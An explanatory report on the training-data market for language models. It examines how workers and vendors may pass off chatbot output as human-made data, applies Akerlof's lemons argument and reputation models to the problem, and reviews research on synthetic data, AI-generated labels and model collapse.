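# Synthetic Data Sold as Human-Made: Incentives, Evidence and Remedies in the Training-Data Market

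## How human training data is bought and where model output can enter

Large language models get most of their general knowledge from existing text, chiefly web pages, books and computer code. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then refine the models with material made to order. They pay people to write example answers, compare and grade a chatbot's answers, and try to make it misbehave. Human data is training or test material of this kind that a developer buys on the understanding that people produced it. Synthetic data comes from a model, whether or not anyone discloses this, and developers use plenty of it openly. Laundering means supplying synthetic data while stating or implying that people made it.

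### What developers buy

Buyers of human training data used to order simple work, such as drawing boxes around motorcycles in street photographs, from enormous numbers of low-paid workers. According to Rutgers, the leading AI labs have largely stopped ordering such work and now buy complex demonstrations of white-collar work in fields such as law, medicine and the sciences.

A written demonstration is a worked example, either a prompt with an ideal answer or a whole piece of professional work. For example, PYMNTS's *Your Daily Life Is Now a Data Product* reports that OpenAI hired more than 100 former investment bankers at $150 an hour to build financial models for share offerings, restructurings and buyouts.

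A preference label is a judgment that one model answer is better than another. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) described how OpenAI's contractors make these judgments. The contractor reads a real user's ChatGPT prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of generated answers. The ratings yield preference labels directly, because the higher-rated of two answers to the same prompt is the preferred one.

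Rubrics are written grading criteria. Because a legal brief can't be tested by running it, as code can, developers pay lawyers to list what a good one must contain. Other people, or another model, then grade answers against the list. Fortune (2026) reported that contractors at Mercor, one of the largest vendors (companies that recruit workers and sell their output to AI developers), grade financial memos and legal briefs this way.

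Red-team data consists of prompts and conversations that people write to make a model misbehave. Developers use it to test the model's safeguards or to train better ones. Consumer uploads are photos, recordings and other material from everyday life that members of the public sell for small sums. PYMNTS names Uber and Instacart among the companies with programmes for such data, and Uber's AI division operates in 30 countries.

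Developers mostly use preference labels indirectly. No company can ask a person to judge each of the millions of answers a chatbot writes during training, so it trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model gives each answer to a prompt a score, r. Developers usually assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores: P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The scores are close to arbitrary at first, and training on the labelled pairs adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the workers' choices. The developer then has the chatbot write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Each label records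 only two answers and which one was chosen, so the calculation is the same if a chatbot made the choice.

### Who handles the data, and what each party can see

The developer writes the specification and receives a file, but may see very little of what happens in between. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) recounts that Anthropic's researchers in 2022 mainly used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They selected the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. By the time of Claude 3, in 2024, Anthropic was further removed from the work, using several "data work platforms" that engaged and managed workers for it. The workers' tasks included choosing preferred outputs, evaluating answers and adversarial testing.

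*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) shows such an arrangement from the buyer's side. The researchers had 7 annotators of their own and 40 from a professional annotation company. They could not communicate directly with the 40, and when they surveyed the annotators about their backgrounds, only some of the outside group chose to respond. The researchers were presumably more curious about annotators than the average buyer is, since they were studying them.

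Some developers recruit data workers directly. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has advertised for generalist annotators to work 16 hours a week as independent contractors. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a Canadian journalist who spent six months at xAI correcting transcriptions and reviewing videos for its chatbot, Grok. A developer that recruits directly can at least interview workers and ask how they did a task.

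More often, a vendor hires the workers. At Mercor, an AI system interviews applicants, and staff then review the interviews. The vendor therefore knows, or should know, who its workers are and what qualifications they hold. It may also know what is on their screens. Law in Action reports that plaintiffs suing Mercor allege the company monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. If this is true, some buyers can see much more than the finished file, but it would still be unclear how closely anyone examines the data.

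Workers receive tasks through a platform, which may belong to the vendor or to a separate marketplace. Surge AI recruits through DataAnnotation, and Scale AI through Outlier. Simpler jobs are available on open platforms such as Appen and Clickworker, where, as *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) explains, people take on microtasks as independent "work providers". The platform's software can log when a worker opened a task, how long it stayed open and perhaps whether text was typed or pasted, but it cannot log the use of a chatbot on a separate phone.

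The worker sees the instructions and the task, but usually knows the project only by a code name and the developer only as "the client". A reviewer, often another contractor, then checks the work. In an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Fowler describes typing rubrics into a spreadsheet-like database and queuing on a 24-hour Zoom call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Between February and April 2026, Fowler joined and lost seven projects on four platforms. On one of them, according to *I Work in Hollywood*, a repost of the essay on askhoma.pages.dev, the job was to grade a chatbot's replies from 1 to 5 and type a justification for each grade. A 22-year-old project manager there oversaw about ten team leaders and data managers.

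Even with several layers of checking, reviewers have only the finished item to judge. They check whether the answer is accurate, whether it follows the instructions and whether the justification makes sense, and a competent model can pass all of those checks. The checks don't establish provenance, meaning who or what produced the data and who handled it. For any single item, the worker may be the only person in the chain who knows its provenance first-hand.

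### Prices, and the cost of generating the same text

Generalist work in the United States pays roughly an ordinary office wage. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a vendor's own estimate for early 2026, puts the average at $31 an hour, with the bottom quarter around $20 and the top tenth above $100. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from the job board AITraining.jobs, gives a higher median of $50 on 5 December 2026, based on 3,262 advertised rates on 49 platforms. The two figures measure different things, since the board counts advertisements, including many for specialists. An advertised rate also does not guarantee steady hours.

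Specialists can earn several times as much. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median for roles open to US residents was $90 an hour, both for mathematics and science and for red-teaming. Pay varied widely by platform. Red-team work paid a median of $50 at Mercor and $150 at AfterQuery, a smaller vendor, while the combined category of law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Some individual advertisements offered more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, lists offers of $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers.

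These rates are for people with credentials, mostly in rich countries. A researcher at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian university research centre, found that rare specialist tasks paid A$400 to A$800 an hour, but most of the workers interviewed did general annotation and normally received as little as A$6 a day, or less.

The vendors have grown large. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as the main brokers for highly qualified workers. Mercor told Fortune that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the US. Handshake AI, which grew out of a student job site, has put 3,000 to 4,000 contractors on a single project, paying them $50 an hour or more to simulate professional tasks from over 400 job titles. Sacra's *$350M/year Mercor for human personality* estimates annualised revenue in April 2026 at $1.1 billion for Handshake,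 $1 billion for Mercor and $350 million for Prolific, a British platform that began with academic surveys. These totals include the money paid to workers.

Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to a company financial document that The Information obtained and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarises in Chinese. At that ratio, a client pays about $135 for an hour that earns the contractor $90. The document also shows that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models.

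Having a model write the same answer costs far less. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word, and a thousand-word answer comes to about 1,300 tokens. At a deliberately high assumed price of $50 per million tokens, the answer would cost about 70 cents, even if the model also generated ten times as many tokens of hidden reasoning. A specialist who spends two hours on the answer at $90 an hour earns $180, about 250 times as much. If the token price were ten times higher, the model's answer would still cost only about $7. In practice, many workers would pay nothing extra, since they already have a chatbot subscription or can use a free chatbot.

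Who gains from the time a chatbot saves depends on how workers are paid. One of the journalists in the Reuters Institute's article worked on commission for the vendor Invisible Technologies, earning more for completing more tasks. A worker paid this way gains from any time saved, while an hourly worker gains only if they are still paid for that time or need to work fast to stay on the project.

### What counts as laundering

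In the simplest case, a vendor orders an original essay from a contractor, who copies the prompt into a chatbot and submits the chatbot's essay as their own. Preference labels can be laundered in the same way, when a worker asks a chatbot which answer is better and selects that one.

An edited draft is harder to classify. Suppose a model writes the essay and a lawyer spends half an hour correcting it. The corrections are human data, but the structure, most of the wording and the choice of what to mention came from the model, so a buyer who ordered human writing has not received it. Unless someone tells the buyer, this is also laundering, though milder. The same work is honest when the buyer asks for it. The journalist at xAI, for example, spent her days correcting Grok's output, and everyone involved knew that Grok had produced it.

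Work usually still counts as human-made after software corrects its grammar. If a physicist works out a solution and has software fix the commas, the buyer still gets the physics they ordered. But if the buyer ordered natural, idiomatic prose, a tool that smooths every sentence has replaced part of the product. The same distinction applies to translation. Suppose a nurse in Lahore writes a careful answer in Urdu and has a model put it into English. The substance is still the nurse's, which is what matters for a medical dataset, but if the dataset is meant to capture how people write English or how they translate, the nurse has delivered model output. Contracts can settle these cases in advance by forbidding all AI tools, as vendors commonly do, or by listing the permitted ones. If the contract doesn't cover the case, a reasonable test is whether the buyer would still accept the item as what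 they ordered if they knew exactly how it was made.

Selling synthetic data openly is not laundering, even if the data is bad. Shao (2026), in *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue*, profiles a Paris company that licenses corporate data and builds simulated office environments for training AI. Customers who buy these environments know they are simulated. Some frauds are not laundering either. A person who invents a medical degree and then writes bad answers without using AI has cheated the buyer, but the answers are still human data.

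Model output can enter a dataset labeled as human-made at three points. The first is the worker, who may submit model output as their own work, deceiving both the vendor and the developer. A vendor that passes this work along in good faith has still supplied synthetic data as human-made, so laundering can happen without every supplier knowing.

Vendors can also add model output themselves, without their workers knowing, and the sums are bigger. A hypothetical vendor might pay two-thirds of its revenue to contractors and keep a third as gross margin. If it generated a tenth of its deliveries with a model and billed them as human work, it would save almost all the pay on that tenth, and its margin would rise from about 33% to about 40%.

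Model output can also enter through independent sellers, who offer photos, recordings or ready-made datasets directly or through a marketplace. No one has necessarily interviewed these sellers, timed their work or reviewed it, and the buyer may have only the files and a statement of where they came from. Companies that license their internal documents also belong in this group, and their staff may have drafted some of those documents with a chatbot without saying so. At all three points, a buyer who cannot tell human-made from model-generated data pays the same price for both, which is the starting premise of the argument that honest sellers will leave the market.

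## The case that hidden origin drives out honest sellers

The argument began with Akerlof's (1970) explanation, in *The Market for "Lemons"*, of why a car that has just left the showroom sells for so much less than a new one. Nobody who buys a new car knows whether it is good or a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but after driving it for a while the owner has a fair idea. A second-hand buyer doesn't, so good used cars and lemons sell at the same price. The owner of a lemon is glad to take that price, but the owner of a good car tends to keep it because it is worth more. Most of the cars for sale may then be lemons, and buyers who realise this offer even less.

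Akerlof compares this to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, but notes that buyers and sellers can presumably both tell good coins from bad, while only the seller of a car can tell whether it is good.

A market can vanish even when every car in it is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. In Akerlof's example, quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every sale could leave both sides better off. But at a price p, only owners whose cars have a quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which a buyer values at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p. Whatever the price, buyers would get on average at most 75 cents' worth of car for each dollar, so nobody buys. If both sides could see the quality, and buyers had enough money, every car would be sold, at an average gain of half a unit.

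Akerlof uses this example to count the costs of dishonesty. Besides the obvious cost, which is what cheated buyers lose, dishonest sellers drive honest business out of existence. In the example nobody buys, so no buyer is cheated and the whole cost is the sales that never happened.

### The same argument for data

Suppose an item of human data, such as a worked answer to a physics question, costs $30 to make and is worth $60 to a developer. A chatbot's answer costs the seller $1 and is worth $10. These figures are invented, but their cost ratio of 30 is well below the ratio of about 250 between a specialist's pay and a model's fee. If the developer can't tell the two apart, and a share q of the items on sale is human, the developer will pay at most the average value of an item, which is 60q + 10(1 − q), or 10 + 50q. Honest sellers need at least $30 an item, so they can cover their costs only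 if q is at least 0.4. At q = 0.35, the developer pays at most $27.50. Honest sellers would lose at least $2.50 on every item, so they stop selling, and the model output left on the market is worth only $10 an item.

The market loses $30, the difference between an item's worth and its cost, for each human-made item that is no longer sold. Replacing the item with model output recovers $9, which reduces the loss to $21. If the honest sellers leave a market of 100 items, 35 of them human-made, the total loss is $1,050, or $735 if model output replaces all of their work.

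The honest sellers in this example all leave at once because they have the same costs. If their costs differ, they leave in stages, and the market can unravel even when it starts in better condition. Suppose 50 launderers and 50 honest sellers each offer one item. Ten of the honest sellers have costs of $20, ten of $25, and so on up to $40.

| Honest sellers | Launderers | Human share | Most a buyer will pay | Who leaves next |
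|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% | $35.00 | sellers with costs of $40 |
| 40 | 50 | 44% | $32.22 | sellers with costs of $35 |
| 30 | 50 | 38% | $28.75 | sellers with costs of $30 |
| 20 | 50 | 29% | $24.29 | sellers with costs of $25 |
| 10 | 50 | 17% | $18.33 | sellers with costs of $20 |

At the start, buyers were willing to pay $5 more than the average honest seller's costs, yet every honest seller eventually left the market. The loss is $1,500. It would be larger if the sellers with the highest costs, who leave first, also did the most valuable work. In a real data market, these sellers would often be the specialists.

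The problem is also worse for data than for cars, because the supply of lemons is limited while a launderer can generate as many items as buyers will take. At a price of $35, a launderer makes $34 an item and an honest seller with costs of $30 makes $5, so q is likely to fall even before any honest seller leaves. The developer can also run a chatbot itself, getting $10 of value for $1, so it will buy only if the purchase beats that $9 gain. It will therefore pay a seller at most 1 + 50q dollars, and honest sellers need q to be at least 0.58 to cover their costs.

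All of this assumes that buyers know q, at least roughly. Akerlof's buyers know the average quality of used cars, but a developer may have little idea what share of the data it buys as human-made really is. If it believes the share is 95%, it will pay up to $57.50, and honest sellers can stay in business however many launderers there are, while the developer overpays.

Mano, Sugiyama and Hayashi (2026), in *Institutionalizing Trust in Data Exchange*, simulated a data market with this problem. In their main set-up, 30% of sellers always sell fraudulent data, and a buyer who receives it notices only 30% of the time. Good data is worth 1 to a buyer and costs 0.4, while fraudulent data does 2 units of damage. A buyer who knew how much of the data was fraudulent would stop buying once the share passed 20%. But a buyer who misses most fraud will see it in only about 9% of purchases, and so may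 well carry on. When buyers had only their own experience to go on, they lost an average of 0.21 units a round, yet 74% of them were still taking part. Mano and colleagues kept prices fixed and did not calibrate the simulation to a real market, so the exact percentages don't mean much. The mechanism seems right, though, so heavy trading doesn't show that a data market is sound.

### Dishonest sellers and tempted workers

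Akerlof's used cars are good or bad before anyone offers them for sale. Economists call this a problem of hidden type. Its equivalent in the data market is a seller who never intended to write anything. Moral hazard is a different problem, in which a seller is tempted to cut effort after a deal is struck because the buyer can't observe it. For example, a physicist might pass a vendor's interview, write forty good answers by hand and then give the next question to a chatbot.

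Interviews and identity checks can keep out people who plan to cheat, but the physicist was honest at the interview and would pass it again.

At a price P, a worker who writes the item earns P − 30 and a worker who uses a chatbot earns P − 1. The difference is $29 whether P is $35 or $350. If cheating has no consequences, a worker who cares only about money will cheat at any price, however many others are honest. Buyers who expect this will pay only what model output is worth. Higher pay deters cheating only if cheaters risk losing it. Many people would still write the item themselves because they said they would, and the market depends heavily on them.

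Some remedies that work for hidden types, such as free samples, fail against moral hazard. In *Signaling in Data Markets via Free Samples*, Ananthakrishnan, Fallah and Jordan (2026) modelled sellers whose data may be precise or noisy and who can commit to giving some of it away before a sale. In some markets, no seller gives any away. A sample can expose bad data, and even a seller with good data may sell less, since buyers need fewer measurements when each one is precise. With enough competitors, however, every seller gives away the maximum. This helps honest sellers, but Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that the samples come from the same source as the data sold later and that sellers can't pick the best ones. A launderer could violate the first assumption by writing thirty samples by hand and generating the next three thousand items.

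### Why using the data doesn't settle the matter

The buyer of a used car usually finds out within months whether it is a lemon, but the buyer of laundered data may never find out. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) set out the usual classification of goods in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Shoppers can judge clothes before buying them and wine after drinking it, but they may be unable to establish the quality of a credence good even after using it. Some economists apply the term to goods that differ in how they were produced, such as organic food or dolphin-friendly tuna, and human origin is the same kind of quality. Organic and ordinary carrots may taste the same, so a buyer who pays extra for organic ones is relying on the label.

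Koutroumpis, Leiponen and Thomas (2020) made a similar argument about data in general in *Markets for data*, before chatbots were common. They argued that a buyer can judge a dataset only by comparing its statistical properties with those of similar datasets, and that seller ratings may not help much when sellers don't know how good their data is. Buyers then have to use provenance as a proxy for quality. A vendor that passes on its workers' chatbot answers in good faith is one of these sellers, because it doesn't know how good its data is.

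Human data is close to a credence good, though perhaps not a pure one. A developer that trains on one physics answer mixed with a hundred thousand others will learn nothing about that answer. But it could train one model on vendor A's batch and another on vendor B's and compare the results, which might reveal a bad batch without showing who was responsible. If the comparison showed no difference, the developer might reasonably wonder what it had paid extra for, and people who think only usefulness matters start from that question.

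### Reputation and repeat business

Akerlof knew that most markets with hidden quality don't collapse, and listed guarantees, brand names, restaurant chains and professional licences among the reasons. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate, because they know whose products to stop buying. This is the main reply to the lemons argument. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when it succeeds.

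In Klein and Leffler's model, no courts enforce promises. If a firm supplies worse goods than it promised, every customer knows by the next period and nobody buys quality goods from it again. That threat doesn't deter cheating if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of honest production, because an honest firm then makes no profit and loses nothing when its customers leave. A firm stays honest only if the future profits it would forfeit, discounted to present value, exceed the one-time gain from cheating. Customers therefore have to pay more than the good costs to make, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money".

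In the data example, cheating saves $29 an item. If the buyer catches one laundered item in twenty, a seller who cares only about money will cheat unless getting caught costs at least 29 / 0.05 = $580. At a price of $35, the seller makes $5 on each honest item, so getting caught must put at least 116 future honest sales at risk. At $50 the margin is $20, and 29 sales are enough. At $30 there is no margin, so the prospect of losing future sales doesn't deter cheating. If the buyer catches only one laundered item in a hundred, the number of sales needed at $35 rises from 116 to 580.

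A worker who passes off synthetic data as human-made in every item will last 20 items on average before the buyer notices, earning $680 at $34 an item. An honest worker has to complete 136 items to earn as much.

Large vendors can meet this condition. Suppose the hypothetical vendor that keeps a third of its revenue and secretly generates a tenth of its deliveries has revenue of $600 million every six months, about the same as Mercor's. It would save about $40 million in pay each half-year. If there is a 5% chance in each half-year that clients find out and all leave, the loss must reach $800 million to deter the vendor, which is four half-years of gross margin. A vendor that expects to keep its clients for more than two years therefore has good reason not to cheat. The chance of discovery is probably higher than 5%, because many employees would have to know about a fraud of this size. At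 20%, the loss of six months of gross margin would be enough to deter it. Klein and Leffler add that a firm's spending on things it can't resell, such as its brand, also keeps it honest, because those things become worthless when customers leave.

The argument from reputation covers a vendor's own cheating, but not how hard the vendor looks for cheating by its workers. A vendor that finds chatbot answers in a delivery has to pay for replacements or tell the client, and it can avoid both by never checking, at least until the client notices. Reputation also gives little protection when a vendor is about to fail and has no future business to lose.

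The model's conditions mostly don't hold for anonymous workers. Klein and Leffler assume that customers know who made each product, but a vendor combines the work of thousands of people, and the developer often sees only the vendor's name. One worker's cheating damages the reputation of all of them, so each has little reason to protect it. The model also assumes that a cheat can't return under a new name, but cheats can do this wherever accounts are easy to open and nobody checks identities. In the simulation by Mano and colleagues, buyers gained 0.54 units a round when the market had shared records of fraud, checks before each sale and verified seller identities. Without the identity checks, buyers gained 0.48 if excluded sellers came back 20% of the time and 0.30 if they always came back.

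The model also assumes that nobody knows when the last period will come. If a worker knows that a project ends on Friday, she has no future work to lose that day. An uncertain ending gives her more reason to stay honest, but not enough if it is likely to come soon. With a 2% chance after each item that the project stops for unrelated reasons, a worker can expect 49 more items. At $5 each they are worth $245, less than half of the $580 needed. The screenwriter Fowler, who lost one project after another, had little reason to count on the next hundred items. A mathematician has much more to lose if she works under her own name, is paid well above what she could earn elsewhere, and expects the work to last.

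An experiment by Dulleck and colleagues also suggests that reputation can disappoint. In it, 936 people played buyers and sellers in a market where, as at a garage, the seller knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't. Letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before made little difference to the market's efficiency. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient either. Liability had a large effect. The customers could tell afterwards whether the service had worked, which a buyer of data often can't, so reputation may do even less for data. Liability would also be harder to enforce for data. The experiment's rules prevented a liable seller from providing too little, whereas a developer that wants to hold a vendor liable has to prove that a model wrote the answers.

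### Formal models of the data market

*The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026), a recent preprint, combines synthetic data, hidden provenance and market prices in a single economic model. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when AI models train repeatedly on model output. In the economic model, each data producer has a provenance score between 0 (all model output) and 1 (all human), and the market's contamination is one minus the average score, weighted by volume. Developers buy data to build AI models, and human data becomes more valuable to them as contamination rises. In the model's equilibrium, named the Synthetic Data Contamination Equilibrium, developers buy what is best for them at the going prices, supply meets demand, and the resulting contamination equals the level everyone assumed when making their decisions.

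The preprint's impossibility result bears most on laundering. If only producers know where their data came from, no payment scheme that relies on observing producers and makes truth-telling their best strategy can achieve the ideal mix of data in every case. This is plausible, but the preprint only briefly sketches a proof. The result also does not rule out a scheme that works in most cases.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov also derives a formula for the best subsidy on each unit of human data:

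s* = KL / (2κ)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far model-generated data has drifted from human data. The preprint defines the harm from collapse as κ × KL, where κ is the weight society puts on this drift. A corrective subsidy should grow with the harm it prevents, but this one shrinks as κ rises. At the preprint's baseline of κ = 0.85, the subsidy is about 0.59 × KL. If κ were twice as high, the subsidy would be about 0.29 × KL. The preprint states this relationship but doesn't explain why it should hold.

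The derivation implies that the subsidy should rise with κ, whereas the published formula has it falling. The derivation gives the marginal benefit of the subsidy, through reduced collapse, as κ × KL / (2s). Setting this equal to a marginal cost C that doesn't depend on κ gives s = κ × KL / (2C). The derivation also includes a penalty for hidden quality, which the final formula omits without explanation. The published formula would make sense if κ measured the cost of the subsidy, because a planner maximising s × KL − κs² would choose s = KL / (2κ). Perhaps the meaning of κ changed between the two. Either way, the formula is not a sound basis for setting a subsidy, and the preprint's simulated fall in contamination from 0.41 to 0.22 under the subsidy deserves little weight.

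A more basic problem is that the preprint assumes provenance can be detected and leaves out sellers who fake it, as noted in its limitations section. Its equilibrium therefore describes a market where synthetic data crowds out human data, but not laundering, where sellers pass off synthetic data as human-made.

Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, study a simpler market where fabricated data is the only problem. A broker asks contributors to take measurements from a bell curve, then sells the results to buyers who want to know its centre. Contributors must pay to collect each measurement but can invent one for free, which the paper treats as moral hazard. If there is only one contributor, the broker can't detect invented numbers. With several, no worthwhile payment scheme makes honesty the best choice regardless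 of what the others do, because if nobody else collects anything, the broker has no real measurements to compare with a fake.

But two contributors are enough for an equilibrium in which both are honest. The one with the lowest costs takes nearly all the measurements, and the next cheapest takes just one. Payments depend on the gap between the two averages, so each contributor wants to match the other, and the only way to match an honest contributor is to measure honestly. This is encouraging for developers because it suggests that a small amount of independent checking could keep a large supplier honest.

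But Chen and colleagues assume that a contributor who hasn't measured anything has no idea where the centre is. A chatbot often gives contributors a very good idea, and it gives them all the same one. Two physicists who paste the same question into the same chatbot will probably submit similar answers, and a scheme that rewards agreement would pay them both.

*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to text and images. Its method compares the statistical features of each contributor's data with those of everyone else's, and pays more for a closer match. In tests, contributors who padded their data with output from language or image models scored worse than truthful ones. Again, honesty is each contributor's best choice when the others are honest. The method could therefore help keep a mostly honest market honest,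 but it offers much less reassurance in a market where most sellers already use chatbots.

### What the lemons account predicts

The account is right only if buyers value human items more than model output but can't tell them apart. A direct test would be to offer developers batches of data, tell only some developers the true share of human work, and compare the bids. If the bids hardly differed, there would be no lemons problem. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes a similar study of AI systems, in which participants choose among systems of hidden quality at a single price while the researchers vary the share of bad systems and how much participants learn about them. The same design would suit buyers of training data.

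If hidden origin is driving out honest sellers, human work with proof of origin should also sell for about the same as work without it, or be unavailable. If developers already pay noticeably more for answers that someone watched a person write, the market has begun to separate human work from synthetic work, and honest sellers have a market for theirs.

If hidden origin is driving out honest sellers, they should be leaving because the price no longer covers their costs, with the most expensive going first. Departures alone prove little, because sellers may also leave when buyers want something else. For example, the leading labs have largely stopped ordering simple image labelling because they wanted other kinds of data.

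Finally, prices should fall as buyers become more suspicious. Prices at the top of the market don't seem to have collapsed, since developers were offering some lawyers $400 an hour in 2026. Buyers wouldn't pay that if they thought they were mostly getting chatbot answers, so either most of this work is human or they haven't noticed that it isn't. The exposure of a large fraud would help show which is true. If reputation works, clients should move from the guilty vendor to its rivals, whose prices should hold or rise. If buyers can judge only the market as a whole, they should offer every vendor less, and the honest vendors with the highest costs should close first.

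## The case that usefulness matters and origin does not

Developers buy training data to improve their models. If a batch of physics answers improves a model as much as the developer hoped, it is hard to say what the developer lost because a chatbot wrote half of them. On this view, buyers should test data, pay according to how much it helps and stop asking who or what made it. The same reasoning can be used against the lemons argument, which assumes that human items are worth more to buyers than model output. If the two are worth the same, honest sellers leave the market because their costs are high, as other high-cost suppliers do.

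Offenhuber (2025) explains in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* that developers judge synthetic data by how well the trained model performs, whereas a court wants to trace evidence back to its source. For example, medical researchers who had too few scans of rare brain tumours trained a model on generated scans so that it would recognise real tumours. Adding even implausible images to the training data can make a vision model more robust, because it learns to ignore incidental details.

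### Developers already train on model output

Anthropic showed in 2022 that a model could take over much of the work of judging answers. In its method, Constitutional AI, a model first criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit a list of principles. It then produces pairs of answers, and an AI evaluator picks the better one in each pair. These choices can train a reward model just as human preference labels would. According to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), Lee and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of training, known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), produced alignment quality comparable to that of training on human labels.

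*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that many systems still use some human supervision because an AI judge can be biased or overconfident. Researchers therefore look for the comparisons where a person's judgment adds most. One method, HyPER, predicts how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels, then uses those predictions to divide the comparisons between people and models. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes a similar approach, which spends a limited human-labeling budget on selected comparisons and leaves the rest to AI.

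Synthetic text is common at other stages of training too. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues note that Meta has described a separate training stage that uses synthetic reasoning data, and that Microsoft trained its Phi models on synthetic textbooks. For FinePhrase, a dataset in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), researchers used a small model to rewrite web text and mixed the results with original text. In all these projects, the developers know which data is synthetic.

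### Models against crowdworkers

A chatbot may do simple labelling better than the person hired to do it. Gilardi and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT labelled texts by topic, stance and relevance more accurately than workers on Mechanical Turk, at about a thirtieth of the cost. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that ChatGPT also beat trained annotators in that study, while *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that it didn't. Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy against the trained annotators' labels, so ChatGPT couldn't be more accurate than they were, but it was more consistent.

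Models have improved a lot since then. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked 73 people and more than 40 model set-ups to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, one particular person or anyone of a certain kind. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time. Crowdworkers averaged about 69% and local linguistics students about 81%. Only one person beat the model, with 95.7%. The crowdworkers cost $41 per 100 examples, but $93 per 100 usable examples, because Hartmann had to discard the work of 23 of the 41.

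Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated 14 classification tasks from political science, such as deciding whether a text contains moral rhetoric. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the texts themselves and gave the same written rules to 165 crowdworkers and 13 models. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most with each other, their agreement averaged 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against the students' labels. On the other seven tasks, the students averaged 0.28 and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44. Crowdworkers agreed with the students much less than the models did. The students had no joint training or practice round, so an experienced team would probably have agreed with each other more than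 they did.

On tasks like these, a crowdworker who secretly used a good model would probably give the buyer better labels. This isn't true of every kind of labelling. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites studies in which models did worse on hate speech and sarcasm, and gave different labels when the prompt changed slightly.

### Testing a batch by training on it

A buyer can also measure usefulness by comparing models trained on different batches. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) did this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, spending equal sums on human and synthetic data. Synthetic data did at least as well at every budget where the researchers tried both. A few hundred dollars' worth brought most of the improvement. The same budgets paid for only 76 to 769 examples from HelpSteer3, a human dataset, and models trained on those barely improved.

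The results changed at larger budgets. Synthetic data stopped helping well before $1,000, and one model got worse at the largest synthetic budget. Human data kept helping, and at $13,000 it overtook the best synthetic result for two of the three models. Developers spend far more than $13,000 on human data. If the pattern holds at their scale, they are paying for improvement that this sort of synthetic data can't provide, and a launderer would be selling them data that stops helping early. Synthetic data from a better generator might improve models further, since data quality seemed to limit the results more than the budget did.

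### Model collapse and the replies to it

Critics of the usefulness view often point to model collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on a dataset of the same size generated by the first, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from about 20 to 28. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, the models got only slightly worse.

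Rare cases disappear first. Suppose one text in 20,000 mentions a certain rare disease, and each model generates 10,000 texts to train the next. There is a 61% chance that none of the first 10,000 mentions the disease, and once it has gone, later models can't recover it from their training data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't usually throw their old data away. They trained a series of models on short children's stories. In each round, they either replaced the training data with the previous model's output or added that output to it. Their largest model, with 126 million parameters, began with a loss (its average error in predicting text) of 1.71. By the fourth round, the loss had risen to 2.23 when they replaced the data but fallen to 1.59 when they added to it. To test whether adding data helped only because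 it made the training set bigger, they also tried replacing the stories with increasingly large sets of synthetic ones. A smaller model's loss still rose, from 1.82 to 2.18.

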